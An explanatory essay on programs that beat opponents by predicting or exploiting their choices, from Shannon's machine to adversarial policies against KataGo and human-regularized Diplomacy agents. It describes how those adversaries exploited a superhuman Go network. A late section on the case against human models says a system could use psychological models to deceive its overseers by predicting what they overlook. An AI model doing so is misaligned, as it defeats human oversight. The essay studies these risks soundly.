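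For example, a person might lose, change his choice and lose again. If he changed his choice after both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicts another change. Its whole record of his habits takes 16 bits, two for each situation.

The random choices protect the machine when it hasn't found a pattern, but once it has found one, a person who knows the rule can beat it. He does the same thing twice in some situation, so that the machine predicts it a third time, and then wins by doing the opposite. His last two responses now differ, so the machine chooses at random the next time that situation occurs, and he can repeat his latest response so that the machine will predict it again. He wins every second time for certain and half of the other times, or 75% overall, if he can keep track of eight situations.

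The two inventors eventually connected their machines and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's simpler machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rewrote both machines as software and played ten games of 200 plays each. SEER was ahead in three of them after 50 plays, but Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. One likely reason is that Shannon's machine adapts faster, since two observations are enough to reverse its prediction, while a SEER counter at +3 needs four.

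Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor without the memory limits of the 1950s. It finds the longest recent sequence of plays that has occurred before and predicts that the opponent will respond the same way as before. The program beat Shannon's machine by an average of 113.7 to 86.3. It also usually beat people, but Breazu and colleagues played too few of those games to report scores.

### A controlled test with people

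Tian and colleagues had 30 volunteers each play two sets of 150 rounds, one against a program that predicted their moves and one against a program that played the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random. The order varied, and the volunteers didn't know that the programs were different. The random program's average winnings stayed close to zero, while the predictor's kept growing. The predictor beat 27 of the 30 volunteers, which would happen by luck less than once in 200,000 experiments.

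The predictor uses a theory from economics that sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take. In this game, the person wins if the two choices match.

- At level 0, she expects the program to repeat its last choice, so she copies it.
- At level 1, she expects the program to assume that she will repeat her own last choice and to avoid it. She therefore switches.
- At level 2, she does the opposite of the program's last choice.
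- At level 3, she repeats her own last choice.

Level 4 leads to the same choice as level 0, so the cycle repeats. The program assumes that people follow the rule for their level about 95% of the time and may change level after each round. As the game goes on, it updates its estimates of the person's current level and how likely they are to change it.

With only two options, however, the four levels make just two different predictions in any round. If the person won the last round, levels 0 and 3 predict that she will repeat her choice, and levels 1 and 2 predict that she will change it. If she lost, levels 0 and 1 predict a change, and levels 2 and 3 predict a repeat. The program therefore in effect estimates how likely she is to repeat or change her choice after a win or a loss, which is close to what Shannon's machine recorded.

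Tian and colleagues also ran the predictor against simulated players who fitted the theory perfectly. These players lost only slightly faster than the real ones, which they take as indirect evidence that the theory captures important features of human decisions. But a predictor that simply counted repeats and changes might have won just as much, and they didn't test one on the same volunteers.

### Competing models in rock-paper-scissors

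Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used several Markov models at once, each of which predicts a person's next throw from a fixed number of previous ones. A model of order 2, for example, takes the person's last two throws and counts what followed the same pair earlier in the game.

Models of different orders worked best against different people, so the program switches between them. Before each round, it checks which model has scored best over the last few rounds and uses that model's choice. In one example, the order-1 model was ahead over the whole game but had scored 0 in the last five rounds, while the order-4 model had scored 3, so the program used order 4.

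Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds for money. The program used five models (orders 1 to 5) against 41 of them and ten models (orders 1 to 10) against the other 11. It beat more than 95% of the students. Its wins exceeded its losses by an average of about 37 rounds with five models and about 36 with ten. Its biggest win was 198 rounds to 47, with 55 draws.

Luck alone typically produces a difference of about 14 rounds over a game of this length, so the average margin is convincing, but the program may have beaten some of the 95% by luck. Wang and colleagues dismissed one student's four-round win over the program as statistically meaningless, and the same standard should apply to the program's narrow wins. The stakes were also low, since losing by the average margin cost a student less than 6 yuan out of an expected 50.

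Most of the program's advantage came from the order of the students' throws. The students threw rock slightly too often, about 35.5% of the time, but a program that threw paper every round would have gained only nine or ten rounds from this, even if the students had never noticed.

The case for combining models is weaker. In the ten-model test, the order-4 model alone would have averaged a margin of 47.7, compared with 35.6 for the combination, and orders 2, 3 and 5 would also have done better. This comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody knew the best order in advance and the students were responding to the combined program's throws. The combination's results also varied less from person to person than the order-4 model's.

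Models of orders 8 and 9 did worst, and those of orders 2 to 6 did best. Wang and colleagues relate this pattern to human short-term memory, which holds about seven items. Lack of data could explain it just as well. There are 6,561 possible sequences of eight throws, so in a game of 300 rounds the current sequence has seldom occurred before.

### Which patterns people show and notice

Psychologists have looked for specific habits behind these results. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reviews the main findings. Some studies found a slight preference for rock, but others didn't. The most widely studied habit is to repeat a throw after winning and change it after losing. In one experiment, changing the reward for a win affected how often people repeated winning throws, but not how often they changed losing ones.

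Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, studied whether people can detect such patterns in each other. *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors* describes their experiment, in which 116 people played 300 rounds in 58 fixed pairs. Players exploited their partners over the course of a game, but far less than was possible. Their throws depended on earlier rounds in complicated ways, and their partners picked up only the simpler patterns.

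People seem to be even worse at noticing patterns in their own play. In Brockbank and Vul's *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight bots, each of which exploited a different regularity in the person's throws. To stop losing, players had to work out how they were predictable and change that, but they failed to outwit the bots.

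Brockbank and Vul also tested people against bots that followed fixed patterns. People readily exploited simple rules, such as a bot that always threw rock after paper, but struggled with longer dependencies. A more recent paper, *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, summarises these results and models people's limits with Hypothetical Minds, a large-language-model agent that generates and tests hypotheses about its opponent.

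These limits help explain why such simple programs win. A second-order Markov model needs counts for only nine pairs of throws. A computer can keep these easily, but few people could keep an accurate tally while playing. The program's advantage over a person may therefore come mostly from keeping better counts.

### Training an adversary on a fitted model of human choices

The programs described so far learn about a person during the game and respond to the choice they predict the person will make next. A more ambitious approach is to build a simulated person first and then train a second program against it, as the developers of Leela's odds networks do in chess.

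The first step is to model how people choose. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network to do this. The network processes events one at a time and carries forward a summary of the past, so its predictions can depend on the whole history. The data came from 101 people who repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards. Of these, 34 had depression, 33 had bipolar disorder and 34 were healthy.

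The network learned to predict each person's next choice. Older models assume a particular learning rule and fit badly if people learn in some other way. For example, a model might assume that people adjust their estimate of an option's value by a fixed fraction of the difference between the reward they expected and the one they received. A recurrent network makes far weaker assumptions but is harder to interpret.

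In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a second program, the adversary, against a fitted network of this kind. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. They then tested the adversary on new people in three tasks.

If $h$ is the fitted network and $\pi$ the adversary's strategy, training of this kind looks for the strategy that maximises

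$$\mathbb{E}_{h,\pi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$, and the average is over the choices that $h$ and $\pi$ would make. The researchers decide what to reward. In a game with two buttons, for instance, they could give the adversary a point whenever the simulated person pressed the left one. The reward depends on what happens in the task, so the adversary gains nothing by explaining a choice correctly unless this also helps it to influence later ones.

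The adversary maximises the sum over all steps, so it can also plan ahead. It can accept a poor result now if this makes the simulated person more likely to choose in its favour later. Shannon's machine, by contrast, takes the next choice as given and tries to match it.

Like an odds network, the adversary may learn to exploit errors that its simulated opponent makes but no person does. Only a test on new people can rule this out, so the third stage of the design matters as much as the training.

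### Beating a superhuman Go program

The same approach can work against machines, which are easier to study because the attacker can use the real opponent instead of a model. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. (This is Tony Wang, not the Lei Wang of the rock-paper-scissors study.)

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they didn't use its internal parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-source program has at least this much access. The researchers also kept KataGo fixed during each attack, so it couldn't adapt.

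The adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Like the odds engines, it searched with a model of a fallible opponent, but it took the opponent's replies from the move probabilities of KataGo's own network. This model differed from the real opponent only in leaving out KataGo's search.

The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game against a strong program. It therefore trained against an early version of KataGo first, then against stronger versions, and finally against versions that searched more positions.

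Wang, Gleave and colleagues' first adversary took advantage of the scoring rules. KataGo passed when it seemed to be winning easily, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead under the strict rules used in computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

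Training a new adversary against this protected version revealed a much more serious weakness. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
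| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the rule against early passing in the first two tests but not in the last two. It is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move even on fast home computers. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

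Despite these results, even amateurs beat the adversary, because it had learned very little about playing Go well. The results therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, since KataGo beats professionals but loses to the adversary. The best responses in poker were similarly narrow.

The attack also shows that a program can be strong on average and still be highly exploitable. If the players alternate colours, the value of a Go match is 0, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which played without the passing rule and searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's exploitability was therefore about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1, so self-play had left it very far from equilibrium.

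### From the program to human players

Other Go programs were less vulnerable to the adversary itself. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting the other programs' moves.

People could adapt the idea more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Here a person gave odds to a superhuman program and won by exploiting its mistakes, the reverse of Leela's odds games.

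Other players have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so programs from different laboratories share the weakness. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, working on a similar method at the same time, attacked a private copy of AlphaZero. Their program won 90% of Go games when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

### How the defences fared

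In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. This gradually stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched only 32 positions per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, using about half as much computing power again. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo searched 100,000. The retrained adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

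*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested adversaries against newer versions of KataGo. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data. After another round of training, the adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

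This last adversary made KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring. People handle these positions easily, whatever the ring's shape. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule, but nobody has established exactly what goes wrong inside the network.

The extra training did make KataGo somewhat harder to exploit. Later adversaries won less often than the original had against an unprepared KataGo, and retraining the original took more computing power for each percentage point gained in win rate. With enough such training, finding an attack might take too much computing power to be practical. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which could expose weaknesses that never show up when a program plays only itself.

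### What the exploiters knew about their opponents

The question mark in the title of Shannon's memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", was appropriate because his machine didn't need an opponent with a mind. It used the same rule against Hagelbarger's machine as it did against his colleagues. Pattern counting works against any opponent whose choices depend on the recent past, whether because of human habit or a relay machine's wiring.

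The Go adversary could find out how KataGo's network would respond in any position, which gave it far better information about its opponent than the other programs had about people. This was enough to beat a superhuman program almost every time, but none of that information was about people, and amateurs could beat the adversary. A high win rate against one opponent is therefore poor evidence that a program can model opponents in general.

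Training a program against a fitted model of human choices gives it information about people, but only about the choices that the model reproduces in one kind of task. For example, the program could exploit a tendency to change choices after a loss without any information about whether frustration, a deliberate strategy or boredom caused it.

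## Whether winning against people requires a model of their psychology

A program can exploit a person's habit without representing what causes it, so we can't tell from a high win rate against people how much the program has learned about them. It can have any of three levels of information about an opponent.

### Three levels of opponent knowledge

The simplest opponent model is a single number for the opponent's weakness, such as a rating gap. A program can use this number to decide how much risk to take, but not to predict which positions this opponent will misplay.

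A behavioural model gives the probability $p(a\mid s)$ that a person will play move $a$ in position $s$, or $p(a\mid s,h)$ if it also uses the history $h$ of the game.

A psychological model represents the causes of the behaviour, such as attention, confidence or fatigue. Let $z$ be the person's state and $c$ any other evidence about it, such as how long he took over each move. The program first estimates the state and then predicts what someone in that state would play:

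$$p(a\mid s,h,c)=\sum_z p(z\mid h,c)\,p(a\mid s,z)$$

Within chess, a behavioural model that takes $h$ and $c$ as inputs could predict as well as a model that represents $z$, but the two differ in new situations. A tired person probably plays worse at both chess and checkers, so a program that has estimated his fatigue should predict worse play in both games, whereas a record of the chess moves people choose late in a long session doesn't help predict how he will play checkers.

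| Method | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | Single number | The user enters a rating gap, which changes how the engine values draws or positions but predicts no moves. |
| KataGo's unequal self-play | Single number | The network receives the ratio between the two sides' searches. |
| Poker opponent models | Behavioural | The model records how often a player folds, calls or raises in each situation. |
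| Leela's odds networks | Behavioural | The policy copies the moves of a human-like network. |
| Shannon's machine and the rock-paper-scissors programs | Behavioural, for one person | The program counts what this person did after similar recent rounds. |
| Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's adversary | Behavioural, with memory | The simulated person is a network fitted to people's choices in one kind of task. |

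Two of the human-choice experiments are harder to classify. In one, Tian and colleagues' matching-pennies program in effect only tracks whether a person repeats or changes her choices, though it looks psychological because it estimates how many steps of reasoning she takes. The researchers didn't check whether this estimate predicted anything else about her.

The adversary's simulated person has a memory that could in principle encode something like boredom, but that memory could also be little more than a running average of recent rewards. We couldn't tell which from good predictions in the same task.

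### How training to win could favour richer models

An engine that gives odds needs its opponent to make mistakes, so it gains from evidence about which ones he is likely to make. Let $u(m,z)$ be the average result of move $m$ against an opponent in state $z$. An engine that knows the state can pick the best move for each one, while an engine that doesn't know it has to use the same move for all of them:

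$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_m u(m,z)\right]\ \ge\ \max_m \mathbb{E}_z\left[u(m,z)\right]$$

Accurate information about the opponent can therefore only help. In the earlier example, the safe move is worth −0.3, and the trap is worth −0.6 if the opponent finds the refutation and +0.8 if he doesn't. Suppose a fresh player finds it 90% of the time and a tired one 50%, and the opponent is equally likely to be either. The trap is then worth −0.46 against the fresh player and +0.10 against the tired one, or −0.18 on average. An engine that can't tell them apart should always set the trap. If it could, it would play safe against the fresh player and raise its average to −0.10, a gain of 4 percentage points in expected score.

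A program could infer an opponent's state from several kinds of evidence. His earlier moves indicate how strong he is, and a run of mistakes may mean that he is tired or has lost confidence. Clock times show when he is in a hurry and which moves he found difficult. If the program recognises him, it can also use his habits from previous games. Versions of Maia retrained on one person's games showed that this improves prediction.

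McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player is about to make a large mistake, which is of more direct use to an odds engine. It clearly beat the simpler methods they compared it with. In a second version of the task, the network predicted whether a significant share of players would go wrong in positions that hundreds of people had faced. Both versions are still behavioural models, and the second doesn't concern any particular person.

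Training an engine to win gives it less incentive to model its opponent than training it to predict moves, because winning rewards information only when it changes the engine's move. If the fresh player in the example found the refutation 75% of the time instead of 90%, the trap would be worth −0.25 against him, which is still better than the safe move. The engine should then set the trap whoever it faces, so knowing about fatigue would not improve its results.

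### What an odds network has no way to learn

Leela's odds networks can't respond to this incentive because they train against another network, which doesn't get tired, run short of time or lose confidence after a blunder. An odds network can't learn to recognise these states from games in which they never occur, whatever inputs it receives.

A network that receives only the board position is also limited by having no access to the clock, the opponent's name or the results of earlier games. The position does contain some evidence, since a player who started with an extra queen and now has only an extra pawn has obviously made mistakes. But the network's output will be the same whether that player is calm with two minutes left or panicking with five seconds left.

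A person's state may also be hard to infer even with better inputs. Nakamura said during his rook-odds match that losing many games had put him "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration. But Kaufman pointed out that both of Nakamura's wins came near the end. A program that inferred frustration from the losses might have expected him to play his worst just before he won.

Making the game complicated may be enough to beat people without a model of their psychology. Kaufman's argument for avoiding even trades applies to every opponent, and the policy requires no information about people except that they make mistakes.

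An engine that is already far stronger than its opponent also has little to gain from modeling them. By the Elo formula, a 50-point improvement raises an expected score of 50% to 57%, but an expected score of 92% only to 94%. A larger handicap leaves more room for improvement, so the incentive to model people is greatest in closely matched odds games.

People also adapt. In the forum discussion that Kaufman started about the bots' millionth game, the regular opponent with about 1,400 games said he often used to fall for stalemate tricks in completely winning endgames. He has since become much more alert to them, so a model of his old habits would now overestimate how well those tricks work on him. Adaptation counts against a fixed model of an individual, but it could favour one that keeps learning, as Shannon's machine did.

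The bots' best-documented error about their opponents is accepting early repetitions from players far too weak to deserve a draw. An accurate rating for each opponent, which is the lowest level of knowledge about them, would largely fix this.

### What the million games could be used for

The odds bots had played a million games by December 2025, more than the 100,000 to 500,000 simulated games used to train each network. The design of the training therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to learning from live play than the number of games, although Leela Chess Zero's totals for the individual bots complicate the comparison a little.

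| Bot | Games against Lichess opponents |
|---|---|
| Queen odds | 697,911 |
| Two or more pieces | 105,663 |
| Rook odds | 95,501 |
| Knight odds | 89,137 |
| Queen for knight | 13,985 |

Only the queen-odds bot has played more games than the developers' largest training sets contain. The rook-odds and knight-odds bots have each played slightly fewer games than the smallest sets contain, and the queen-for-knight bot has played far fewer. For these three handicaps, the developers would have to combine live games with simulated ones.

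The design problems apply at every handicap. The live games cover a wide range of opponents and time controls and come from many versions of the bot, and people chose when to stop playing. To learn from this mixture, a network would need the opponent's rating and remaining time as inputs. The developers would also have to limit how many games each person contributed and test the network on people whose games were not in its training data.

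A more modest plan would keep the simulated opponent but make it more realistic. Maia's training data included few queen-odds positions, but people have played nearly 700,000 games against the queen-odds bot. The developers could retrain a human-like network on people's moves in those games, then generate as many new games against it as they liked. This would improve the model of people's behaviour without adding a model of their psychology.

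### Diplomacy, where a program has to know how people play

In chess, an engine that knows nothing about people can be unbeatable in practice from a level start. Diplomacy is different. In this board game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. Everyone writes down orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but making progress without help is very hard.

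Researchers mostly study the no-press version of Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. A player with 10 centres scores 34% if three others have 8 each. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3%.

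With seven players, equilibrium play guarantees very little because, as in the three-player game of heads and tails, the players may be following different equilibria. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used DORA, a program that learned entirely from self-play, to test how much this matters. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the usual guarantee applies.

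In the full game, each style of play worked best among players who shared it, and neither was simply stronger. A single program based on human data did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, while a single copy of DORA did badly against six human-data programs.

Earlier programs had shown signs of the same problem. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. The self-play version did better among other self-play programs but worse among programs that imitated people.

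One remedy is to keep self-play close to human play throughout training. The program starts from an imitation network, whose policy $\tau$ predicts what people do, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Here $u$ is the expected reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from human play. If each action $a$ has a known average reward $Q(a)$, the solution is

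$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, although the second is worth 0.1 more. The program chooses the better order 11% of the time with $\lambda=1$, 23% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$, and almost always with $\lambda=0.01$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore shifts the program from imitating people towards maximising reward.

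*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this penalty to search. In chess and Go, the programs won more than 85% of games against the imitation network and also predicted human moves better than it did. Ordinary tree search had made Maia's predictions worse, so the penalty seems to explain the improvement. The odds developers could use the same method to build stronger human-like opponents for training.

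*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then combined the penalty with self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, draws $\lambda$ at random for each simulated player, so it trains among players ranging from close imitators of people to more calculating ones. It uses a small $\lambda$ when choosing its own moves. The researchers trained two versions with different ranges of $\lambda$.

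Four programs each played 50 games of Diplomacy, with one program and six people in each game. The 62 people who took part knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. A separate test mixed the same programs with a range of other Diplomacy programs.

| Program | Training | Score among people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
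| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with some more calculating simulated players | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to an imitation network | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that knowledge of human play helps in this game. Its lead over BRBot in games with people is less than one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't show which of the two is stronger. A mistake by the contractor who ran the games also caused many of the first 80 or so to end too early.

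BRBot is the Diplomacy counterpart of an odds network, since it learned to beat a fixed imitation of people. It did well among people, but it scored 10 percentage points lower than Diplodocus among other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues say this is because a best response adapts to the imitation network's peculiarities, and because that network makes terrible moves more often than people do. BRBot therefore misjudges positions where one side must defend accurately. An odds network could pick up the same faults.

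Starting training with human data was not enough. Another version began with a network trained to imitate human play and continued with ordinary self-play, but its predictions of human moves got worse during training, and it scored only 15% among programs.

The only information Diplodocus needed about people was how they behaved. It used an imitation network and a range of values for how calculating a player might be, and it could not recognise individuals because everyone was anonymous. Conversation might require more. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a self-play program with a chat channel would almost certainly not end up using English, but learning a language is different from learning how a particular person feels.

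### The case for systems without human models

Some AI safety researchers would prefer advanced systems not to model people at all. Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in early 2019 in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which is about artificial general intelligence, not game engines. They define human models broadly, including models of what people want or approve of as well as imitations of how they think or behave.

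Their main concern is independent checking. Suppose a system designs a public transport network that looks good to human inspectors. If the system has no information about people's judgement, the design probably is good. If it does, it may have found a design that appeals to inspectors but works badly. Similarly, they argue, a high test score is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if he prepared by studying past tests.

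Odds engines are a small example. When a self-play engine offers a piece and a strong player sees nothing wrong with taking it, his judgement is some evidence that the offer is unsound. It is weaker evidence against an odds engine, which is trained to prefer positions where people misjudge the reply. In chess, he can check the move with Stockfish, whose evaluation doesn't depend on what people find convincing, but a city has no equivalent check for its transport plans.

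Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A system that mistakenly pursued some abstract puzzle without limit would be bad, but one that had learned what people value and pursued the opposite could be worse. A good psychological model would also help a system deceive its overseers by predicting what they will overlook and how they will react. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

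They add the more speculative risks that a detailed simulation of a person might be capable of suffering and that a system that predicts agents might come to contain one with goals of its own.

On this argument, it matters which of the three levels a game program has reached, even if all three win equally often, because they carry different risks. A rating gap is useless for manipulation, and a network that predicts chess blunders can exploit people only at chess. A model of someone's confidence and attention would be useful in other settings too.

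Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties with their proposal. People want AI systems to do things for people, and such tasks are hard to specify without any information about what people want. Even abstract puzzles contain clues about the people who wrote them. Imitating human thinking may also be the most effective way to build capable systems, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind.

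Other researchers have replied that human oversight makes a system safer, and that the system learns about people from it. Feedback on how a system reasons reveals more about the overseers than feedback on results alone. Banning human models would therefore rule out some of the best tools for catching bad reasoning. A very capable system might also start learning about people on its own if they affected its goals.

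Developers can reduce the incentive for a system to model human psychology by choosing what they train it to do. A self-play Go program gets feedback only from the rules, so its training does little to reward modeling people, however strong it becomes. Training a system to beat people while giving them odds rewards such modeling directly, as would training it for sales or marketing. Choosing a different task doesn't help when the work inherently involves people.

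### Comparing people with equally strong programs

The most direct experiment would match an odds bot against people and against programs as strong as those people. The programs should include both human-like networks and weakened engines, because the two make different mistakes. An ordinary Leela network should play the same opponents under the same conditions, to show which opponents the odds bot does better against than the ordinary network.

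| The odds bot gains against | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of opponent | General skill at playing with less material |
| People and human-like networks, but not weakened engines | A behavioural model of human mistakes |
| People only | Something human-like networks lack, such as time pressure, fatigue or personal habits |

These outcomes could also occur together, to different degrees. Comparing the bot's gain against people with its gain against one kind of program requires four sets of games. If a fifth of the games are draws and the rest split evenly, a 50 Elo difference between the two gains would be twice its standard error with about 660 games in each set. That is a small number for bots that have played a million games.

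The closest thing to a result so far is Kaufman's informal finding that people and equally strong human-like networks do about equally well against the bots. He also thought that against traditional engines, the bots would still clearly do better than normal engines, but by a smaller margin. He gave no figures. Taken at face value, his impressions suggest that the bots succeed through a combination of general skill and behavioural modelling, because a human-like network has no mood or fatigue to exploit.

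That conclusion isn't secure, however. People might make better use of an extra piece than a human-like network does but be hurt more by time pressure, and the two effects could cancel out. Repeating the comparison at a slow time control would help separate them.

### Changing the inputs and probing the network

A second experiment would train two networks on the same live games and give only one of them the clock times, earlier moves and opponent's identity. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of the networks' predictions and their results against new opponents. The results matter more, since better predictions may not change any moves. Researchers could also give the network that receives the extra information clock times from a different game. If its moves stayed the same, it wasn't using the clock times to choose them.

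A network might also infer facts about its opponent that nobody supplies. Researchers can look for these with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. Karvonen (2024) did this for playing strength in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained two small language models only to predict the next character in the moves of 16 million Lichess games, written as text without the players' ratings.

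Karvonen then trained probes to distinguish games in which White was rated below 1550 from those in which White was rated above 2050.

| Model | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

Even an untrained network with random weights passes on enough information about the moves for a probe to be right about 70% of the time. Only the additional 20 percentage points or so are evidence that the trained models learned to estimate strength. When Karvonen had the probe predict the exact rating instead, the average error was 150 rating points for the trained model and 215 for a random network.

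Karvonen also tested whether the models' estimate of skill affects their play. He found a direction in the activations that corresponds to skill. One method was to subtract the average activations in 2,000 low-rated games from those in 2,000 high-rated ones. Adding this direction while the larger model played Stockfish's weakest level raised the model's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%. When games began from positions reached by 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that the model treats the random moves as a sign of weak players and continues in the same style.

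This is the best evidence that a network can learn something about players without being explicitly trained to. But that knowledge amounts to a single number, learned through training to predict, and the models used it to imitate players of the right strength rather than to beat them.

Later work has gone in other directions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) cites Karvonen but studies how networks anticipate future moves. Maia-2 and Maia-3, the newer networks built to play like humans, receive the players' ratings as inputs, so they don't need to infer them.

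The same technique could test an odds network. A network trained against one fixed opponent should contain little information about ratings beyond what the board reveals, whereas one trained against several opponents of different strengths might learn to tell them apart. A probe for time pressure could succeed just by recognising an endgame, because players usually have less time late in the game. It would therefore have to beat a classifier that receives only the position and the move number, and changing the activations it reads should also change the engine's choice of traps.

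### Testing transfer to another game

None of these experiments would by itself show that a network has a psychological model. A network that had learned only how chess players behave when short of time could still predict blunders from the clock, and could even contain a readable estimate of time pressure.

Better evidence would be that the program's estimates transfer to another task. Researchers could ask volunteers to play a long series of chess games, broken up by rounds of another game such as checkers or rock-paper-scissors. The program would estimate each volunteer's state throughout the session from the chess games alone. Researchers would then check whether these estimates predict when the same person plays unusually badly at the other game.

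The comparison has to include simple predictors, such as the person's rating, how long the session has lasted and how well people usually do at that stage. People tend to tire, so a program could predict a general decline without learning anything about the individual. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested their adversary on new people, which is a demanding test of a behavioural model. A psychological model should also work for the same people in a new task.
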